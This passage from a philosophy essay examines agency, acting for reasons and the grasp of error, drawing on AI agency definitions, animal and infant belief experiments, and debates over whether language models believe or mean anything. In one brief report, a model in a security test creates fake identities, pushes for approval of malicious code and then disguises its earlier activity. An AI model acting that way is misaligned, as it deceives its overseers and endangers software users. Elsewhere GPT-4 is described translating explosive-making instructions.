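Butlin makes a stronger claim about some of these programs. A program that uses *model-free* learning learns only that turning right at this junction brings points. One that uses *model-based* learning represents where each turn leads and, separately, how much each place is worth, and uses both to choose. Suppose the room on the right loses its ten points. The model-free program has to go there a number of times before it stops turning right, whereas the model-based program can change its choice as soon as it registers the room's new value. Butlin concludes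 that model-based systems act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and therefore act for reasons.

This is close to Davidson's primary reason, with the represented route in place of the belief and the represented value in place of the pro-attitude. So Butlin can keep conditions 1 and 2, but he doesn't require the program to understand that its map of the maze might be wrong.

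Dung objects that calculations like these can take place in a system without giving the *system* a reason. When you reach for a cup, your brain represents possible movements and their results, but you can't reflect on these representations or experience them. You have a reason to pick up the cup, but probably not for each small correction your wrist makes. Frankfurt's problem about the pupils therefore also arises for a system that represents the outcomes of what it might do.

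### Reasons as one dimension among five

Instead of looking for a single property that all agents share, Dung describes agency along five dimensions and gives each system a profile.

| Dimension | A little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after disturbances | Working out which action has the best expected outcome |
| Autonomy | Starting to behave without anyone's prompting | Learning about the world and acquiring new goals |
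| Efficacy (direct impact) | Acting in a virtual world, or with a human supervising | Acting on the physical world without help |
| Planning | Having learned that some things are useful for getting others | Making coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | Perhaps some intelligent animals | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons |

Bacteria have a little of the first three. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but a great deal of everything else. Dung sees no need to rank such different profiles by overall agency.

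Efficacy depends on what a system is connected to as well as on the system itself. Dung attributes no efficacy to language models that only produce text for people to read. The same model gains efficacy, without learning anything, when it is connected to a program that carries out its commands. If agency is supposed to be a fact about the system, it is strange that a system can gain more of it through a change in its connections alone.

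In Dung's account, condition 1 is false, because something can be an agent to some degree without acting for reasons. He suggests a demanding standard for acting for reasons, which a system meets if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

Dung sets a lower standard for belief. Beliefs must combine with one another and with different motives, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence. Changing in this way is a form of error correction that doesn't require a concept of belief. Rejecting a reason as a bad one may still require a grasp of error, but that would make the grasp of error a requirement of the most reflective kind of agency, not of belief as such.

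### The mouse on the ice

Computer scientists have tried to define agency precisely enough to test for it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as an engineer could, but it isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

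Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

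If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30, so it should choose right. Now change either the cheese or the ice:

| | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse lands where it chose with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that switches to the left in both new situations passes the test. On the very slippery ice, it goes left because that is now the best way to end up on the right.

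Further experiments show what the mouse is after:

1. Change the ice or the cheese while keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the mouse's policy changes.
2. Make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, then move the cheese. If the mouse no longer responds, its earlier responses depended on what its choice would bring about.

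Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best available choice. Real mice don't always do so. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse ends up, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

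The mouse has to be "aware" of the changes only in the sense that they come early enough for its policy to adapt, for instance through repeated trials, which doesn't require belief. This timing requirement is also why the definition gives two different answers about a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning as a whole process is an agent, but the program it produces usually isn't one if it has stopped learning.

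So Kenton and colleagues keep condition 1 in name only. They describe agents as systems "moved by reasons", but these reasons are outcomes the policy adapts to. Such reasons need not involve beliefs, so the rest of the chain has nothing to apply to.

### What the system was trying to bring about

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention with which an agent acts. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. In general, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good as the one it took, had that other action guaranteed the outcome.

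Their recommender system is a numerical example. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama, and the system has access to each user's taste. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. Users watch whatever matches their taste, and everybody watches addictive material. The system scores 1 when a user watches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the system shows everyone addictive material, which has an expected score of 1. If it had shown everyone comedies, the drama lovers would have stopped watching and it would have scored 0.5. But if the drama lovers were certain to watch whatever it showed them, comedies would also score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, matching the addictive material. So the system intended to make the drama lovers watch. Comparing addictive material with dramas shows that it also intended to make the comedy lovers watch.

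Ward and colleagues refine this idea in two ways. First, they allow a group of outcomes to be intended together, but only if no smaller group would be enough to motivate the action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and none of these would have been enough by itself. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't part of what she intends. Second, they consider outcomes case by case. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the system scores 1 whatever it has shown, so it didn't intend that outcome.

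In this version, the calculation uses the agent's own picture of what its actions will do and what it wants to happen. These are Davidson's belief and pro-attitude in mathematical form, so Ward and colleagues keep condition 2. The definition doesn't require the agent to have the concept of belief, because its picture of the world needn't include the fact that it has such a picture.

They also give a version for observers who can't look inside a system. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once we guarantee the outcome. They tried this on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by telling it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but carried on if the user had suggested an apple.

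In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned it. Alternatively, mentioning C-4 may have led GPT-4 to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful.

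The first explanation is about what GPT-4 took the instructions to be, and the second is about what it was aiming at. The change in behaviour fits both. Davidson held that we can't work out what someone wants without also working out what they believe. So an observer who drops belief from the definition of intention may still need belief to interpret the results. But this requires only that the system meet condition 2, not that it know it could be wrong.

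### The typologies of 2026

Recent work has mostly followed Dung in describing kinds of agency instead of looking for one definition. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can have more or less of each. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when there is dust on the floor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand in a current may follow the same kind of path as the larva, but it isn't using anything to accomplish a task.

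Chai and Railton define learning as detecting that an outcome differs from what the system expected and revising its expectations, so error correction is among their basic capacities. They list self-reflection and understanding other minds, which come much closer to a grasp of error, among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. On their view, unlike Davidson's, a grasp of error would be something agents develop after the basic capacities.

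Fourie (August 2026) asks what type of agent an AI system might be. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Hardly anyone disputes that a company is a collective, legal, non-human agent. Calling an AI system an individual legal agent would be much more controversial, and calling it a moral agent more controversial still.

Fourie's interest in the legal case comes partly from a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. During a security test, an unreleased model called Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It may be hard to trace such behaviour to any particular person's decision, and Fourie thinks legal agency could be useful here without any claim that the system is morally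 responsible. But a legislature can make something a legal agent by passing a law, which can't give it reasons or take them away. So the legal category doesn't help decide whether condition 1 is true.

### Is this only control?

A defender of the chain can accept most of these findings and reply that they are about control. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, a bacterium controls its direction, and a driver controls a car. On this view, even very sophisticated control does not amount to *doing* something. The driver is an agent because she is driving to work and has a reason for doing so.

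O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, gives an example that supports this reply. She imagines a computer with states that work like beliefs and desires. When it has certain information, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on that desire. Neither the designer nor the surroundings determines what it will do. Yet it isn't clear that the computer *itself* is in control, since it could just be a place where various causes produce their effects.

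But Davidson's account has the same difficulty. Critics complain that if a belief and a desire cause the action, the explanation leaves out the agent. The climber had a belief, a desire and presumably the understanding that he might be wrong, but he still didn't let go of the rope intentionally, so something else was missing.

It is also unfair to class everything that controls something with the thermostat. O'Brien contrasts a cat stalking a pigeon with a bee, which she imagines flying at some nectar even when it can't get through. When a large dog appears, the cat gives up, lies down in the sun and watches to see whether the dog will leave. It revises its view of the situation, and its desire for the pigeon no longer drives its behaviour. O'Brien supposes that the cat doesn't take the dog's presence as a reason and can't judge that going on would be a mistake. A child who stops reaching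 for an apple because it belongs to her friend can do both. O'Brien still argues that the cat is an intentional agent, and that the child's further abilities mark out a special kind.

The defender could also give up the word "agent" and talk only about intentional action. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider at a lower level than intentional action, and the chain might hold only for intentional action. That would be a large retreat, because Frankfurt never claimed that the spider acts intentionally, and the chain was supposed to explain the difference between acting and having things happen to one.

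To avoid the retreat, the defender has to explain the spider's case without calling the spider an agent. He might say that the spider's walking differs from the boy's moving its legs with strings only in where the cause lies. A clock's hands can move because of its own spring or because somebody pushes them, and nobody thinks the clock acts in either case. But a spasm in the spider's leg also comes from inside the spider, and a spasm isn't walking. When the spider walks, it adjusts each step to the ground and to its other legs, and it can recover if it slips. According to condition 1, the walk merely happens to the spider, like the spasm and the pull of the strings.

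## What infants and animals show

Finding a creature that clearly has beliefs but lacks the concept of belief would refute Davidson's condition 3. If experiments instead showed that a creature has the concept but no language, they would refute only his claim that the concept comes from talking to others. The chain from agency to the grasp of error would still hold, and more creatures would satisfy it. Most of the famous results with infants and apes threaten only the claim about language.

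### Maxi's chocolate

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. They then asked the children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came back. Three-year-olds usually choose the cupboard where it actually is. In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of similar tasks and found that children are right about half the time at three years and eight months, and do better as they get older. Researchers now give similar stories to language models.

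Another version is about children's own mistakes, which makes it closer to Davidson's example of the coin. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked them what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds answered "pencils", although they had said "sweets" a few minutes earlier.

This is awkward for Davidson. The child said the box held sweets, then found that it didn't. She corrected her error, but she doesn't seem to understand that her earlier view was false. If belief requires that understanding, she didn't believe there were sweets in the box even when she said there were. Davidson was willing to call a baby's first words preliminaries to thought, but that is much harder to say of a child who talks in sentences.

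A Davidsonian could instead say that the child has the concept of belief but is confused by the question. Some evidence supports this. In 1991, Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée asked three-year-olds to post a picture of what they expected to find before they saw what was there. These children were better at remembering what they had thought. So a three-year-old's wrong answer may partly reflect how hard it is to recall an old belief while thinking about the pencils.

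### Where toddlers look

Other psychologists looked for signs of the concept in children too young to answer questions. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 56 infants, aged about 15 months, a woman hiding a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. For some infants, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. These infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy, as though they expected her to search where she had left it.

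If the infants thought she had a false belief, they had the full concept of belief well before they could discuss anyone's mistakes. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested a simpler explanation, that infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. They could then predict what the woman would do without understanding that she took anything to be true.

In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra recorded where two-year-olds looked before a person reached for a hidden object, and 17 out of 20 looked first towards the place where she would wrongly expect it to be. Later attempts to repeat this have had poor results. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concludes that the method doesn't reliably prompt two-year-olds to predict actions at all. This removes an important piece of evidence that toddlers understand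 false beliefs, but it doesn't show that they lack that understanding.

A large collaboration called ManyBabies 2 then tested whether viewers make a more basic distinction, between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the 703 adults clearly made this distinction in where they looked, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. Toddlers in the pilot studies had, however, anticipated actions from a person's goal. The study didn't repeat Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, which measured how long infants looked after the woman had acted, but its results make it risky to base an argument about Davidson on where toddlers look.

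*Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* describes a more elaborate ability. The infants first have reason to think that a woman did not see an object change location, and then discover that she could see it through a one-way mirror. The paper argues that, to revise their view of what she believes, infants must keep some record of *why* she would believe it. A Davidsonian could say that they only correct their record of what she has seen. This would still be a sophisticated way for infants to correct their own error, but they could do it without thinking of it as an error.

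### Apes watching films

Christopher Krupenye and colleagues adapted the looking test for great apes in 2016. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a film in which a man watches somebody in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is away, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man comes back with a stick to hit the haystack where he thinks the figure is hiding. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack in anticipation of his strike, 20 looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. In a similar film about a hidden stone, 17 out of 22 looked first at the place where the man would expect the stone to be.

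The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that features of the films, such as the figures' colours and movements, had drawn the apes' attention to the right places. Krupenye's team replaced the figures with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked towards the target in the same way. The apes could still have been using Perner and Ruffman's rule about where people last saw things.

In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues let apes handle a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes found that it was also opaque close up, while others found that they could see through it. Both groups then watched a film in which an object was moved while a man was behind a similar barrier. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked where the man would search if he hadn't seen the move. Since both groups watched the same film, the apes must have used their own experience of the barrier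 to work out what the man could see.

If the apes also understood that the man was wrong, they have the full concept of belief without language. That would count against Davidson's account of where the concept comes from, but the apes would satisfy condition 3. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill suggest instead that an animal can keep track of where others have *registered* an object without thinking of them as representing anything truly or falsely. On this view, the apes would treat the man's information as out of date rather than false.

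### Declining to answer

Other experiments test whether animals monitor their own certainty. In the 1990s, David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin called Natua to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let him skip a trial and get an easier one. He used it most for tones just below 2,100 hertz, the tones he was most likely to get wrong.

Robert Hampton gave two rhesus monkeys a memory test in 2001. They saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to be tested on it or to take a less attractive reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, so they were declining the test when their memories were poor. In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to classify bursts of noise as short or long. A rat got six food pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining the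 test. The rats declined more often when the noise was intermediate in length.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that beliefs and desires of different strengths are enough to explain why all three species seem to know when they might be wrong. Suppose a rat is 90 per cent confident that a noise was long. Answering "long" is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 pellets on average, which is better than the three it would get for declining. If it is only 50 per cent confident, answering is worth 6 × 0.5 = 3 pellets, so even a slight dislike of risk makes declining the better choice. A weak belief has less influence on what the rat does, so the rat doesn't have to do these sums or think about its own confidence. Carruthers explains the monkeys' choices in the same way, since a faded memory leaves only a weak belief about the picture.

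A Davidsonian can't accept this explanation as it stands, though. Carruthers denies that the animals think about their beliefs, but he still holds that they have beliefs. If he is right, rats have beliefs without the concept of belief, and condition 3 is false. The Davidsonian has to say that some state other than belief guides the rat's choices.

Chimpanzees can also reconsider a choice they have already made. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let them choose one of two cups, then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. In a further experiment, they were more willing to swap when the food could have been in more places.

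A chimpanzee could behave like this without the grasp of error that the title suggests. It could simply think that the food might be in the other cup, which is a thought about the cups rather than about its own guess. Thinking "my guess might be wrong" would give it the same reason to take the smaller reward. In a task this simple, the food is in the other cup exactly when the guess is wrong, so the choice can't show which thought produced it.

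### Looking again

An animal that doubts one piece of evidence because of another seems closer to the woman with the empty pocket. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes how Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues tested for this with two boxes, each containing a reward. Lenses in the windows made a reward look larger from one side and smaller from another. Participants chose a box, then saw the rewards from the other side. When the two views conflicted, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from the top before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not.

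The participants also tended to look first in the place their earlier belief had favoured. O'Madagain and colleagues conclude in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* that the participants were comparing the reasons for that belief with the new evidence, and recognised that either could be wrong. They had at least kept the old information, whereas Malcolm's dog may have lost its old information when it saw the cat in the maple. But conflicting signals about a grape could make an ape look again without any thought about its beliefs.

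In another version, a partner pointed to the other box. Children of both ages then tended to check again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. This fits Davidson's idea that other people teach us that we can be wrong. But the apes did check when their own two views conflicted, which fits less well with his claim that we couldn't learn it any other way.

### The stone in the box

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues went further in *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, published in *Science* in 2025. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave a chimpanzee a clue about one of them. Once the chimpanzee had chosen, it got a clue about the other box and could choose again. A strong clue was a window through which it could see food, and a weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

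The conference summary *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that 15 chimpanzees took part in the first two experiments and switched much more often when the weak clue came first. If the order had made no difference, an effect this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand repetitions. But the chimpanzees did not always choose rationally. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that across the five experiments, they made rational choices two or three times as often as other choices.

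In Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Engelmann said that an animal can revise its beliefs without thinking about the evidence. The further experiments were meant to test for such thinking and to rule out simpler strategies.

| Simpler strategy | How the researchers tested it | What the chimpanzees did |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the latest clue | Gave the strong clue first, or the weak one | Switched mainly when the second clue was stronger |
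| Notice only the best clue | Took away the box with the strong clue, leaving one with a weak clue and one with none | Usually chose the box with the weak clue |
| Count the clues | Repeated a rattle, or replaced the repetition with the sound of food dropping into the box | Switched more often after the new sound |
| Switch whenever the experimenter reveals something | Revealed something that left the first clue intact | Switched less often than when the clue turned out to be misleading |

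Some of these tests are better than others. A chimpanzee that simply preferred seeing food to hearing it, and hearing it to getting no clue, would pass the first two. In the third, the new sound came from a second piece of food, so a chimpanzee might have switched because it expected a bigger meal.

In the sound version of the last test, the chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have made the rattle, so the rattle was no longer evidence of food, but a leaf couldn't have made it. In the picture version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a clear screen that left the original evidence intact. The 22 chimpanzees switched more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen. Chance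 alone would again produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand.

Philosophers distinguish two ways for evidence to count against a belief. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* gives the example of someone who remembers having tomatoes in the pantry, looks, and finds none. This evidence *overrides* the belief because it shows that there are no tomatoes. He can change his mind without thinking about his memory. Evidence *undermines* a belief if it only removes the reason for holding it. If you learn that the friend who told you it was raining is unreliable, you lose your reason to believe it, but it might still be raining. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to undermining evidence requires thinking about evidence, so the stone seems to be the test they need.

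Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, doubt that it is. They suggest that the chimpanzees' new evidence overrides the old evidence instead of undermining it. Perhaps a chimpanzee sees a stone where it expected food, concludes that there is no food, and tries the other box. But the leaf isn't food either, so it should have had the same effect. It didn't, which suggests that the chimpanzees connected the stone with the rattle they had heard earlier.

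Engelmann, in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, imagines the chimpanzee thinking, "I used to believe food was in there because I heard it in there." A Davidsonian can instead suggest a thought that doesn't mention belief, namely that the thing that rattled was a stone. That thought and the information that the other box may contain food are enough to make switching sensible. The chimpanzee must remember the rattle and change its view of what caused it, which is more than Malcolm's dog had to do, but it needn't think that its earlier view was false.

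Krupenye, who wasn't involved in this study, thinks it shows some kind of reflection. But in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he is agnostic about what the chimpanzees are thinking and suggests they may think mainly in pictures. The Davidsonian's explanation would also work if the chimpanzees pictured a stone making a noise.

The 2026 summary adds an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when the chimpanzee couldn't see that evidence. The 22 chimpanzees switched more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. So chimpanzees may take account of disagreement after all, at least when they can tell who is better informed. The statistical evidence is much weaker here, since chance alone would produce a difference this large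 about 4 per cent of the time.

Niederl and Virányi raise a more general problem about earlier studies. Whenever an animal learns through repeated disappointments that a source is unreliable, the disappointments alone may explain its behaviour. This problem applies to an experiment with dogs in which a person pointed to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, and finally became reliable again. In the last stage, the dogs tended not to follow her pointing, but they did follow a new person's. They might have thought that she was unreliable, or they might have stopped associating her pointing with food after finding containers empty.

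*Non-verbal rationality?* reports that 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs responded unselectively when an informant proved unreliable. Selective distrust is therefore a poor test for belief, because two-year-olds who can already say where they think a ball is would fail it.

### What behaviour could decide

Niederl and Virányi propose a better experiment. An animal learns separately that there is food at the end of two tunnels, that one tunnel is opaque, and that a competitor will take the food if it can. If the animal chooses the opaque tunnel the first time the competitor is watching, earlier disappointment with that situation can't explain its choice. But the animal might be thinking only about what the competitor can see, so a Davidsonian could accept the result and still deny that the animal has any idea of being wrong.

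Behaviour can be evidence that an animal has beliefs even if it isn't proof, so it would be unreasonable to ignore it. Roskies compares it to a rash, which is evidence of Lyme disease even though people can have either one without the other. She also points out that Davidson would attribute beliefs to a person based on what they did, even if they happened to say nothing.

Wordless behaviour could refute Davidson's claim about language. If apes kept predicting other animals' mistakes in unfamiliar situations, where rules about seeing and searching gave the wrong answer, it would become perverse to deny that they understood false belief. Condition 3 is much harder to refute in this way, because the behaviour would have to convince a Davidsonian that an animal had beliefs but lacked the concept of belief. He will say that an animal with simple behaviour has no beliefs, and if more sophisticated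 behaviour changes his mind, he can say that the animal has the concept as well.

The three-year-old with the sweet box is a better counterexample because she can tell us that she thinks there are sweets inside, which is evidence that she has a belief. Her later answer suggests that she doesn't understand that this belief was false. Better experiments might show whether she fails to understand this or only fails to remember it.

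Much of the remaining disagreement about the chimpanzees concerns what to call a belief. Both sides can agree that a chimpanzee expected food because it heard a rattle, and gave up that expectation when it saw the stone. A Davidsonian may refuse to call the expectation a belief, but it does what condition 2 requires of a belief, because together with the chimpanzee's desire for food, it explains why the chimpanzee chose the first box.

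## Whether artificial systems have beliefs and desires

Nobody in the dispute about the chimpanzees doubts that they expected food, but it is controversial whether machines have even simple beliefs like this. When a language model writes that a file is in a certain folder, some philosophers deny that it believes the file is there, and others deny that its words mean anything at all. If they are right, the model fails condition 2, which says that acting for a reason requires a pro-attitude and a belief. It would then not be acting for a reason, whether or not it could grasp that it was wrong.

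### What the interrogator can't see

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for thinking machines. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight. Turing held that if the interrogator can't tell which is which, we should say that the computer thinks. Davidson objected in "Turing's Test" (1990) that the interrogator observes too little of what can be seen from the outside. He didn't require the interrogator to look inside the computer, because he thought we could understand people without looking inside them.

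Suppose the interrogator in a Turing test asks about the weather and reads "It's raining" on the screen. A radical interpreter would learn what a stranger means by such words by noticing that she says them when it rains. The interrogator sees only text and can't check what prompts it, so he reads the words as English. A computer that arranged words correctly without meaning anything by them would therefore do just as well in the test as one that meant what it wrote.

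Davidson also thought that a person or machine can mean something by its words only if it has a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers. A computer straight from the factory would have no such history, so on his view it would mean nothing by its answers, however good they were.

Engineers can provide some of the evidence by letting us watch a machine at work. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) mention PaLM-E, a Google system that connects a language model to a robotic arm. If someone asks it for a bag of potato chips from the counter, it finds the chips and picks them up, so an observer can see what it connects with the word "chips". A history takes longer to acquire, but a computer that had spent long enough among people and things could meet Davidson's requirements, whatever it was made of.

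Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts much of the point about history but rejects Davidson's conclusion, arguing that something without the relevant history would lack some thoughts but could still think. He imagines Robo-John, who comes together by chance in a sandstorm and behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he isn't talking about Plato, because Plato had nothing to do with his saying it. A brain kept alive in a vat couldn't think about Socrates either, but it could still dream of a pink elephant. Kuczynski thinks the dreaming brain would understand that a four-legged creature was moving about, since understanding what a leg is only takes knowing what legs do. It would also be as good at mathematics as anyone.

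Davidson could reply that knowing what legs do requires other concepts, such as walking and standing. If nothing in the world ever caused any of the brain's thoughts in the right way, it is unclear how the first such concept got its content. Mathematics is a harder case for Davidson, because the number seven didn't cause anyone's thoughts about it. But Kuczynski doesn't claim that computers think, and his best examples depend on the brain having experiences, which a computer may lack.

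Perhaps machines could come to share a world with us gradually, since a history with other speakers can be longer or shorter. *AI in society* (2022) develops this idea from triangulation, Davidson's model of two creatures responding to each other and to the same object. Its central notion is "convergent cause", in which each party responds to the object and to the other's response. For example, a person sees a robot vacuum circling a muddy patch and moves a chair out of its way, and the robot changes its route. The more a person and a machine adjust to each other, the further they have converged, and we can measure their convergence without first deciding whether the machine is intelligent.

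The article treats thought as requiring more than convergence. A vacuum cleaner that reported "dirt" wouldn't distinguish soil from crumbs or fur, so it would lack the concept of dirt. Deer respond to a predator and to each other, but their return to the meadow doesn't show that they think the alarm was false. The proposal therefore keeps Davidson's threshold between coordination and thought. Measuring how well people and machines coordinate may be useful, but it would take another argument to show that a machine thinks if it coordinates well enough.

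### Which bat?

A language model learns mostly from text written by people who interacted with the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that this gives the model's words any meaning. They argue that what a speaker says depends on what she intends, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes she has seen the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to be talking about that. Even so, most people would judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to matter more than the obvious interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and a speaker has to use them according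 to one set of conventions rather than another. On their view, Sita does this if her concept of the flying mammal explains why she said "bat", even if she never thinks about conventions. A child could therefore meet this standard without having the concept of meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models don't mean anything by the words they output. Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. The number doesn't record what the token means, so "bat" gets the same number in a story about caves as in a report on a cricket match. Training then teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of model can learn from sequences of amino acids, and nothing available to the model indicates whether its tokens stand for amino acids or words. So when a model outputs "bat", there is no fact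 about which kind of bat it means. We supply a meaning because it is useful to us, much as we might read a sentence in an ant's trail that happened to spell one out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning".

Their claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates it layer by layer with information from the preceding words. The updated vector for "bat" after a paragraph about caves differs from the one after a paragraph about cricket, and the difference affects what the model outputs next. This vector is at least a candidate for what Sita has, an inner state that corresponds to one meaning and explains what she says. If a model produced her sentence with no context, there might be no fact about which bat it meant, but models seldom work without context.

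Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* texts would plausibly end up with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as one trained on English, and would produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the outputs depend on statistical patterns in the text rather than on its meaning. But two things can be internally identical and still mean different things. In a case that Kuczynski takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, two molecularly identical people think about different men because each has seen a different one. The two models might likewise differ in meaning because their texts came from different communities.

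Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's names may refer to things because the model got them from people who used them to refer. In their example, a person whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye call Lucy knows of the mathematician Peano only from an unreliable website that credits him with one of Gödel's proofs. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got his name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to go on using the name for the same man. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, it would no longer refer to Peano.

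That may be right about Lucy, but it leaves open whether a model could have such an intention. The argument can't show that models lack beliefs and intentions, because that is one of its premises. Meaningless outputs also wouldn't prove that a model had no beliefs, since someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs.

### A model that plays Othello

Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes a text. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: an inner state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to some process of selection. They argue that language models satisfy all five. Training does for a model what natural selection did for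 Millikan's frog, so a model's state could be wrong even if the model had no concept of error. They answer the objection that training selects only for predicting the next word by arguing that representing the world often helps with prediction. For example, the next word of a physics textbook is easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

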